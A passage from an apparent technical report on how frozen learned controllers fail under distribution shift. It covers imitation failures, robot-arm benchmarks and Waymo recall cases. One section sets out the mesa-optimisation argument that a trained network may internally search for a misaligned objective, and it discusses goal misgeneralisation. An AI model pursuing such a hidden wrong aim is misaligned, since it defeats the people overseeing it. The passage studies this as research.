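De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by showing imitators their own previous action in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. These imitators needed many more demonstrations to do as well as imitators without that information, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results from a driving simulator, where a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the human's actions better than one that didn't, but needed human intervention more than twice as often.

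Hiding the misleading input doesn't always fix the problem. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that copied its last velocity command. When its developers withheld that command, the controller relied instead on the measured velocity, which carries much the same information. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that no fix for one such case has yet been shown to transfer to another. It also notes a rival view, that the failures come from the shift caused by feedback, as in compounding error, rather than from confusion about causes.

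### Robot arms that repeat the old task

The best recent tests use vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put three of these models in familiar simulated scenes and asked for a feasible task that differed from the training task. π0.5 did what the instruction asked in 13.2 per cent of attempts and completed the old training task in 60.9 per cent. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4 and 78.6 per cent.

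This looks like goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues also require that the policy could have done the intended task. Fang and colleagues have some evidence that π0.5 often could. When they removed the object that belonged to the old task, its success on one set of new instructions rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, so in many of its failures it had the skill but used it on the wrong object. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent, so it seems mostly to have lacked the skill as well.

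Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, sorted 381 simulated runs of π0.5 by what the arm did after they changed the scene or the instruction. In 69 per cent it carried out a familiar behaviour from training, in 27 per cent it followed the new requirement at least approximately, and in 4 per cent its movement broke down. In nine runs they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm accurately tracked the object that had taken the old target's place and ignored the one named in the instruction.

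Increasing the original demonstrations from a quarter to the full set didn't help, and success on swapped positions and changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the training tasks. More varied demonstrations did help, including on a real arm. With 400 demonstrations in one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts at new positions. With 400 spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and a training method that paired the layouts raised this to 35. However, varied data helps only with the conditions it varies. In simulation, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations that varied where a bowl should go. The retrained policy mostly stopped putting the bowl in the old place, but it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object.

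Ordinary benchmarks can hide all this. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never saw any instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that did. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction in simulation. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes. Their training data had paired every input with a demonstrated action, so holding still was never the correct response during training.

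### What freezing does to a wrong aim

In the boiler, the aim is the number w, and freezing the weights freezes w. The policy then computes its commands from its inputs and weights, without using the training objective. If the radiators are scalding, nothing corrects this unless someone changes the weights or adds a separate control.

Frozen weights do keep a wrong aim from drifting into a worse one, and a manufacturer who finds that aim in one boiler knows that every boiler with the same weights has it.

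Retraining may not remove a wrong aim either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. They tested each agent on pairs of objects that it had never had to choose between. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. If the same is true of real controllers, a policy retrained for a new aim may still partly pursue the old one.

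*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world reduces incompetence, but also helps a policy with the wrong goal plan how to achieve it.

### A search process inside fixed weights

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a stronger possibility, that a trained network might itself be an optimiser, searching through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls this mesa-optimisation. A network with frozen weights can still do this, just as a chess program can find new moves without changing its code. If every door in the training mazes is red, the internal objective could be "reach something red" instead of "reach a door". In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, such a network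 would work out new routes to the red objects instead of the doors.

Their argument for why training might produce a searcher is that search copes well with variety. Suppose training has 1,000 units of effort to spend, and building a network that can do x units of search in each situation costs 10x. The rest goes into ready-made responses, spread over N situations that each need a different one. Each situation then gets

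- (1,000 − 10x)/N + x

With 5 situations this is 200 − x, so search is a waste. With 100 situations it is 10 + 0.9x, so more search is better.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They warn against inferring that a system searches from the results it produces, since a bottle cap keeps water in without optimising anything. They were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent aim. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it.

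Later studies give more reason to think that trained networks can search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and changed its behaviour by altering them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), another study of a Sokoban network, concludes that mesa-optimisers exist. But planning in Sokoban serves the goal that training rewarded, so it is not evidence that networks search for ways to reach a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure for fast answers to discourage search. The argument therefore seems weak for a small network that balances a scooter, and more relevant to large models that plan a robot's whole task.

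### Telling the two failures apart

An engineer can't tell from a sealed boiler's logs which rule the policy follows. The engineer has to separate temperature from pressure, for example by letting out a little water and waiting for the temperature to settle. If it stays at 60 degrees, the policy follows temperature. If it rises by 10 degrees for every 0.1 bar lost, the policy is probably following pressure. Erratic heating points to lost skill.

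A single test rarely shows what an agent's aim is. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it was just moving right.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test that compares how probable a path is if the policy is pursuing a goal with how probable it is if the policy is following a fixed table of reactions. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that showed lost skill. But they constructed these paths by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds. Their definition also requires a low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that they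 never specify how low.

Some behaviour is hard to classify as either lost skill or skill applied to the wrong aim. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), an arm told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing reached smoothly for the place where the bottle usually stood, though the bottle wasn't there. This could be a skilled movement towards the wrong aim or a failure of perception.

There is little evidence from real machines. Apart from the 40 attempts per policy on Chen and colleagues' arm, the clearest case is Fang and colleagues' test with a row of three identical cups. They gave a real arm 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one for each of the others, then ran ten trials per instruction. The arm touched the correct cup in 20 per cent of trials when asked for the left one and 30 per cent when asked for the right one. For driving, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that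 the standard measures are too confounded to show whether recent gains come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts. Waymo has had software that put one priority above another, but such a ranking need not come from training. The tests on real arms changed the instructions and the objects on the table, but none involved a worn joint, a faulty sensor or a leak.

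## Evidence from robot arms and legged robots

Engineers test bumped cameras and miscalibrated joints, mostly in simulation and mostly on vision-language-action models. Developers usually build such a model by taking a network that already relates pictures to text and training it on recordings of robots at work. The policy takes in camera images and a written instruction, and often a position reading from the arm itself. It outputs commands in chunks. In most of these models each command is relative, such as "move the hand 2 centimetres left of where it is now". A few give an absolute position for the hand to reach, and this difference matters when the calibration is off.

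The usual test is LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tasks come in four suites of ten, one of which has longer tasks. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations of these tasks, freeze its weights, and run the policy from 50 fixed starting states per task. The simulator checks the outcome, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. Recent models nearly always succeed, and the one in *NF-VLA* (2026) did so in 1,967 of 2,000 attempts. But the table, camera and arm are the same as in the demonstrations, so the score doesn't measure how well the policy would work if, for example, the camera slipped.

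### Moving the camera or the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten released models on the same tasks while varying seven other things, one at a time. Average success was 91 per cent under the original conditions. It fell to 68 per cent with new background textures, 65 with reworded instructions, 61 with either different lighting or rearranged objects, and 51 with noisy images. It fell furthest with a different starting pose for the arm, to 31 per cent, and a different viewpoint for the outside camera, to 28.

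The size of the drop varied a lot between models. Moving the camera cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1 to 59.7 per cent and π0's from 94.2 to 15.8 per cent. Starting the arm in a new pose cut π0's success rate to 6.6 per cent, although the motors, camera and objects were the same as in training.

Some of the variation depends on whether the policy also uses a camera on the arm's wrist. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8 per cent of attempts after the outside camera moved. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's picture with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts. With both pictures black, success was close to zero. The wrist camera made these policies more robust, but only because its position on the wrist did not change.

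### Eleven changes to the hardware

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the robot and its mounting. It varied eleven properties, including the position of each camera, the calibration between camera and arm, the strength and rate of the commands, and the size of the gripper's rubber pads. Each property had five levels of change. From the mildest level to the harshest, for example, the camera's twist increased from 2 to 25 degrees and the shift in the robot's base from 1 to 15 centimetres. The levels are not measurements of how far real robots drift.

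Nine models made 881,500 attempts. The eight that ran on all four suites averaged 93.2 per cent success with the original hardware. Their average fell to 91.4, 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 per cent over the five levels.

At the middle level, moving the outside camera reduced performance to 44.8 per cent. Commands that were 20 per cent too strong or too weak reduced it only to 90.8 per cent. Feedback makes up for much of the error in the commands, as it did for the scooter with a motor of the wrong strength.

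Errors in the direction of commands reduced success more than errors in their strength. When every command was rotated by 10 degrees, average success fell to 75.2 per cent. If the policy plans a 10-centimetre movement as relative commands and the robot carries them all out without a new image, this rotation leaves the hand 1.7 centimetres from its target. With an absolute target, the arm's controller recalculates the remaining distance at each step. If each step tried to cover all of it, the distance would shrink from 10 centimetres to 1.7, then to 0.3. X-VLA, the only one of the nine models with absolute targets, averaged 96.8 per cent over all five rotations, against 97.6 with correct calibration. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 67.3. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison only suggests that absolute targets help. X-VLA was also not robust to every change, succeeding only 29.5 per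 cent of the time when the outside camera moved.

Changing the control rate gave the most surprising result. The policies had trained at 20 commands a second, and Cui and colleagues predicted that other rates would do little harm. At 5 commands a second, average success fell to 15.3 per cent. In training, the arm completed only about 17 per cent of each commanded movement before the next command arrived, so the policies had learned to command large movements. At the slower rate, the arm completed about 64 per cent of each movement. In one replayed chunk of eight commands, the hand travelled 17.4 centimetres instead of 4.8.

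The slower rate also meant that OpenVLA-OFT received new images every 1.6 seconds instead of every 0.4. It then succeeded only 10 per cent as often as normal. Allowing four times as much simulated time raised this to 21 per cent, while restoring the original interval between images raised it to 80 per cent. The weights were the same throughout, so most of this failure could be fixed without retraining.

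### The same weights and the same task

These tests change only the setup and keep the weights, instruction, objects and definition of success the same. A drop in success therefore can't be caused by changes in the policy or a harder goal. However, the new setup could make the task impossible, in which case the test would provide no evidence about the policy.

Cui and colleagues checked whether the tasks were still possible under the changed conditions. For rotated commands, they replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added. These succeeded about as often as ordinary replays, even at 25 degrees, so a controller that knew about the fault could do the tasks. For moved cameras, they checked that the relevant objects stayed in view. Some object was out of view in 5 per cent of the camera tests, but these cases don't explain the large drops, since OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell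 to 23 per cent in one suite where every object was in view. In the few conditions where their own controllers could not confirm that the task was possible, at least one of the learned policies succeeded.

The policies weren't told what the fault was, so their task was harder than that of a solution that relies on knowing it. For some faults, this is a weak explanation for failure, because X-VLA coped with rotated commands without being told, and any policy with a camera can in principle observe that the hand is moving the wrong way. The benchmark shows that policies with fixed weights fail under these faults, but it doesn't test whether policies that keep learning would do better.

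### Changes in the middle of a task

Conditions can also change during a task, as when a camera slips. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 22 changes made before a task starts and 20 made during it, such as moving an object, blocking the arm's path or interrupting the camera feed. People reviewed each changed task over six rounds to confirm that it still made sense. In the final test of 17 policies on eight tasks, changes before the start cut each policy's average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes during the task cut it by 17 to 33.

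Success rates depended on whether the change came before or during the task, but not always in the same direction. LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video along with its actions, succeeded in 6.3 per cent of attempts when the camera had moved before the start and 60.8 per cent when it moved partway through. When the place to put the object moved instead, the model did better if the move came before the start (56.7 per cent) than during the task (29.2 per cent).

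One experiment tested whether policies use what the camera shows after a change. In half the runs the policy kept receiving live images, and in the other half it repeatedly received the last image from before the change. When an object moved mid-task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4 per cent of runs with live images and in none with the frozen one. In undisturbed runs, live images raised its success rate by 51.5 points, so their benefit shrank by about 46 points when the object moved. OpenVLA-OFT therefore still used the live images, but poorly. The benefit shrank on average for all five policies in the experiment, by between 4 and 20 points.

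Sending the policy new images more often did not reliably improve success. Across five kinds of mid-task change, average success was 21.6 per cent when the robot carried out each whole chunk of commands, 24.1 per cent when it carried out half, and 19.2 per cent when it carried out an eighth. Pausing after the change worked much better for four of the five policies, bringing them to within about 3 percentage points of their undisturbed success, but it made OpenVLA-OFT worse. A robot that pauses also needs a way to detect the change, which is a separate problem.

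### Several changes at once

The scooter failed only when a stronger motor was combined with a late reading, and robot arms can fail in the same way. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, five policies had success rates of 70 to 88 per cent under one change and 87 to 99 per cent under another. If the two effects were independent, one would expect success rates of 63 to 87 per cent under both changes together, but the actual rates were 9 to 13 per cent.

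Five quite different policies all scored close to 12.5 per cent under the combined condition, which is what a policy scores if it always succeeds at one of the eight tasks and never at the others. The policies may all have failed the same seven tasks, and the combined condition may have made those tasks impossible. Ruling this out would require checking that the tasks could still be solved.

Fei and colleagues found a milder version of the effect with OpenVLA-OFT. They tested pairs drawn from six kinds of change, with 2,000 runs for each. If the effects were independent, a change that preserves 80 per cent of the usual successes and one that preserves 50 per cent would together preserve 40 per cent. The policy consistently did worse under the pairs than this calculation predicts. A maker who tests faults one at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how well a policy copes with a worn-out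 robot.

### Whether the ordinary score predicts the rest

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models with 22 changes to images, instructions, position readings, commands and surroundings. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. They report that the models ranked differently after the changes, but the reordering is modest. The best two and the worst two kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.88, where 1 would mean no reordering. CogACT rose from fifth to third. AVA-VLA scored a point more than CogACT on the ordinary tasks but almost nine points less after the changes.

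Other results make the ordinary score look less useful. X-VLA had the highest ordinary score in the hardware tests but ranked sixth of eight after the hardware changed. Among top models, ordinary scores often differ by a point or two, while scores after a change can differ by tens of points.

Two models appear in most of these studies, so comparing their results across studies gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on which changes were tested. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over all the changes in each study.

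| Study | OpenVLA-OFT, unchanged | OpenVLA-OFT, changed | π0.5, unchanged | π0.5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 69.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Cui and colleagues | 96.6 | 76.1 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, before the start | 97.1 | 58.9 | 93.3 | 66.7 |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, during the task | 97.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 | 73.8 |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | 92.5 | 48.6 | 97.0 | 62.7 |

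An average score also doesn't show which faults a particular model is vulnerable to. Adding an irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to under 1 per cent of its usual level, while five other models kept 60 per cent or more of theirs. π0.5, the best model overall, almost always failed under strong motion blur.

The studies disagree about at least one fault, errors in the position that the arm reports to the policy. Cui and colleagues added errors of up to 5 centimetres, and average success at the middle level barely changed. Chen, Li and colleagues found similar errors to be among the most damaging of their 22 changes, with models keeping only 39 per cent of their usual success on average. Both studies included OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and the sizes of the errors overlap, so the software that connects the models to the simulator may be responsible for the disagreement.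 In the newer study, one model also lost about a third of its success under motion blur of any strength, from barely visible to severe, so something besides the blur may have differed in those runs. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the size of the drop.

The effect of an error depends on where it enters the control loop. When Cui and colleagues put a 2-centimetre error only into the estimate that the arm's own controller uses, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 47 per cent. It was 96 per cent when only the report sent to the policy was wrong. A faulty joint sensor on a real arm would probably corrupt both the estimate and the report.

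### Real arms

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The fine-tuned policy succeeded every time in normal conditions. They then disturbed the motor calibration and the communication with the arm, added a neon light and stray objects, corrupted the camera images, and passed spoken instructions through imperfect speech recognition.

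When disturbances were added to the task of picking up a blue bowl, the success rate of π0 trained with 25 demonstrations fell from 100 per cent to 37.5 per cent over 40 attempts. With 50 demonstrations it fell to 60 per cent, and with 100 it fell to 65 per cent. All three versions had a perfect score without disturbances, so the ordinary test did not reveal these differences. A training method that prepares the policy for the worst disturbances raised the success rate with 25 demonstrations to 92.5 per cent.

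Drops in a policy's success in simulation predict real drops only roughly. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called ACT on five real tasks and compared its results with simulation under the original conditions and six changes, with 20 real attempts in each case. Simulated success explained only about half of the variation in real success. The relative effect of each change carried over better. The percentage of its usual success that the policy kept after a change in simulation was, on average, within 12 points of the real figure. That is accurate enough to roughly compare, say, a change in the light's colour with a change in an object's size, but not to certify a robot. The comparison covers only one small policy and no mechanical faults.

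### Legs and unfamiliar homes

Almost all of this evidence comes from arms with a fixed base, which makes errors easier to recover from. In a trial version of their benchmark, Cui and colleagues delayed every command by 0.4 seconds, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97 per cent to 1 per cent. They left delay out of the final version because software around the policy can correct for it by waiting until the arm has settled and then planning again. This works because objects such as a bowl stay where they are while the arm waits.

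A walking robot can't always wait. If it behaves like a rigid pendulum with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above its feet, and it starts to topple from rest without correction, its lean doubles in those same 0.4 seconds. Developers usually train walking policies in simulation, where falls do no damage, so an error in the simulated motors, delays or ground contact affects the real robot in the same way that the missing cart damping affected Xu and Tran's pendulum. Varying the simulated physics helps, and so does memory that lets a policy with frozen weights infer its load or footing.

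The best recent evidence from legged robots comes from tests in new surroundings, not tests with damaged hardware. In September 2026 the company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), stressed that the robots had no new training. They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

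爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report on the same test, says that the best version succeeded in 237 of 420 trials and describes the evaluation as blind. The two versions used the same robot and task data, so the difference in their results is good evidence for broad training. The best version still failed 183 times, but those failures were not necessarily falls or accidents, because an unfinished bed also counts as a failure.

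Another company, Physical Intelligence, has shown that a learned skill can transfer to very different hardware. Its model π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold on much smaller ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The model had trained on the industrial arms, but only for other tasks. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such transfer works.

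### Are the failures harmless?

The failures in the simulated tests seem to be harmless, although a benchmark that records only success or failure doesn't show whether a robot stopped or swung its arm across the table. None of the studies above reports an injury rate or gives a reason to think that a typical failure injures anyone.

Some failures involve movements that could be dangerous. At the slow control rate, the hand moved more than three times as far as it should have. With oversized gripper pads, policies picked up a mug and dropped it on the way. When the motor calibration was off on Guo and colleagues' real arm, π0 sometimes knocked the bowl over. Guo and colleagues skipped the tests with external forces because those could have damaged the robot. The same errors from a heavier arm beside a person could cause an injury.

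### Narrow data and broader training

A stronger objection is that most of these policies had been fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations, with one camera position and one robot, so we would expect them to depend on that camera position. The humanoids' results in unfamiliar homes suggest that broadly trained models can be less brittle, and the performance drops on LIBERO don't establish a limit on what frozen policies can do.

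But customers also use narrow fine-tuning to get a working robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which developers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's models on it and run the result on their own machines. A small warehouse that records a few dozen demonstrations with its camera in one place would be training its policy much as the benchmark policies were trained. The complaint about narrow fine-tuning therefore weakens the evidence about the best models more than the evidence about the robots people will install.

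Broader training reduces the drop. Besides the rise from 9 to 56 per cent in unfamiliar homes, *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that extra pretraining raised a real arm's score on long tasks with unfamiliar objects from 47.5 to 82.5 per cent, though with only ten attempts per task. Training on more than 20,000 simulated recordings with varied conditions raised OpenVLA-OFT's score on Fei and colleagues' benchmark from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Increasing model size is a less reliable way to improve performance. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which tested 12 models with frozen weights, larger models did not consistently do better.

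The extra training mostly helps with changes similar to those it included. In Fei and colleagues' experiment, success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, while success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3. Cui and colleagues tested this retrained model on their hardware changes. It did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the outside camera moved, turned or changed its field of view, but scored within 2 points of it on everything else, including wrist-camera changes and rotated commands. The extra training brought no benefit on average on the changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

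Retraining a policy on a small amount of data from changed conditions can greatly raise its success rate, but the gain depends on the kind of change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* retrained π0.5 with ten recordings for each of eight tasks under five kinds of change, then tested it on other tasks. Success with an obstacle in the arm's path rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent. Success after camera changes, which the training also included, rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent.

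Adding random disturbances to training is not enough by itself. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 this way, its average success under 17 simulated disturbances was 61.8 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent when it was trained without them. Their method, which keeps choosing the disturbances that currently do the most harm, reached 76.6 per cent. Errors in the commands remained the hardest to handle. With a constant offset in the arm's movements, the improved policy succeeded 42.3 per cent of the time, up from 23.0, whereas with noisy camera images its success was back above 90 per cent.

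Developers can make a policy much less sensitive to a fault by anticipating it. The evidence is weaker for faults they did not anticipate, and weakest for those that change how the arm moves without changing the camera image.

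## Evidence from robotaxis

Robotaxis drive in ordinary traffic, where a wrong command can injure someone. American law requires their operators to report safety defects by filing recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The operator can usually send the cars new software or change where they drive, without bringing them to a garage. Five recalls that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, filed between December 2025 and November 2026 describe cars that kept going when they should have stopped or entered places they should have avoided.

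Waymo writes these filings itself, and in them it doesn't mention distribution shift or specify which parts of the software were learned. Waymo is known to use neural networks widely in its cars, and it identifies the affected vehicles partly by their software version, so it is reasonable to infer that each car's software stays fixed between releases. Any judgement about which kind of shift a case involved is also an inference.

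### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a human, because any of them might do the same on faster roads.

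Slowing down does not restore the grip a car loses in deep water, because the water carries part of the car's weight at any speed. For a rough calculation, a car can be treated as a watertight box that weighs 2,200 kilograms and has a flat underside of 9 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. In 30 centimetres of water, it displaces 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 cubic metres, so the water carries 1,350 kilograms of its weight. The tyres press on the road with the other 850 kilograms, or 39 per cent of the usual load, and their grip for braking and steering falls roughly in proportion. In 40 centimetres of water, the car floats. Real cars let water in, which reduces the lift.

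Deep water changes how a car responds to its controls, but the Waymo car made its mistake before it lost any grip, when it detected the water and drove on. The case looks more like a new operating regime, in which the right action changes from continuing to stopping. Waymo's software had the relevant information and responded too weakly, whereas the doubt about Tesla's visibility warnings is whether the system notices bad conditions in time.

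Waymo does not explain why the defect was limited to faster roads. The software may have treated stopping there as dangerous because the car behind might not stop. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic did cause trouble during a power cut in San Francisco and an outage in Wuhan.

On the day of the incident, Waymo adopted an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which Waymo says they are meant to operate, without changing the driving software. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May. Narrowing the domain works quickly, but only if someone can predict where the water will be. For example, a burst water main on a dry day would not trigger a weather control.

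### Closed freeway lanes

Knutsson notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that construction zones can challenge driverless cars when lanes, cones and signs change quickly. The first events Waymo lists in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened in Phoenix. One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled closures.

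On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger in one of the cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside because either can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software assigns a penalty of 8 to staying in the car's lane beside a hazard, such as a lorry drifting over. Entering the coned lane carries a penalty of 20 if the lane is closed and none if it is open, so the expected penalty is 20p, where p is the software's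 estimated probability that the lane is closed. If p is 0.9, the expected penalty is 18 and the car stays in its lane. If p is 0.3, the expected penalty is 6 and the car drives between the cones. But the car would also drive between the cones with p at 0.9 if the designers had set the penalty for a closed lane at 8, because the expected penalty would then be 7.2.

In the first version, the car no longer recognises a closed lane, so it has lost a skill. In the second, the car seems to pursue the wrong aim competently. This would count as goal misgeneralisation only if the ranking of hazards came from training, and Waymo doesn't say whether it did. If engineers wrote the ranking by hand, it was a design error. In both versions, the likely shift was a new operating regime. The car, its sensors and the road surface could all have been normal, but cones and signs had changed where the car was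 allowed to drive.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down helps even when the software can't determine whether a lane is closed. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

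In the autumn, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the new recall documents, eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to be the ones that KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places in an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

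The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED reports that the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new events came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide the following week and filed two more recalls on 19 November. The closed-lane recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November it still had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways.

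The cars failed in different ways. They missed signs at ramps in April, drove between cones in May, and tried to pass a police roadblock in November. Each correction may have helped mainly with situations like those that had prompted it, as extra training did for the robot arms. The counts can't confirm this because they don't include the closures that the cars handled correctly or the miles they drove on freeways. The June software may therefore have greatly reduced the rate of incursions without ending them.

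### An officer the car could no longer see

The other recall of 19 November concerns intersections where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

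Together, those two accounts suggest that the car stopped when told to and moved off once it could no longer see the officer. An officer overriding the traffic lights creates a new operating regime, and the blocked view makes that regime harder to handle because the latest camera image no longer shows the officer's signal. The software has to remember the signal and keep obeying it until someone cancels it. A frozen policy can do this only if it has learned to or engineers have programmed it to.

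### A fault that arrived with an update

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses, an earlier example in this report of a regime in which the usual manoeuvre is wrong. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars responded to the buses by stopping or beginning to stop, but then moved off while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

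Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and this feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

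Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the car moves out of the way whenever the software estimates a chance above 50 per cent that it is blocking a bus. When a bus has stopped to let children off, the old prediction method gives 30 per cent and the car waits, but the new method gives 60 per cent and the car moves. The new method might still be more accurate on average, so a test of the predictions alone could show an improvement. The rule for getting out of the way is unchanged, but it now receives inputs unlike those it worked with before.

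This could happen without any change to the buses or the law. A changed sensor is the closest of the five kinds of shift, because the rest of the software received different information about the same scene, but the change came from the car's own software. The case may not have involved a neural network, since Waymo doesn't say whether the prediction method or the rule was learned.

Freezing the software between releases doesn't reduce this risk, because the fault arrives with a release and freezing keeps it in place until the next one. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo identified the cause in October and began installing a correction on 5 November, outside the normal release schedule. The last of the 3,067 affected vehicles received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of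 12 citations linked to the behaviour, and no collisions.

Keeping each software version fixed helped with the repair, because Waymo could identify the release in which the behaviour began and install the same correction in every car.

It is unclear how well the correction worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether it was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes NHTSA's document, adds that the total number of incidents is hidden and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

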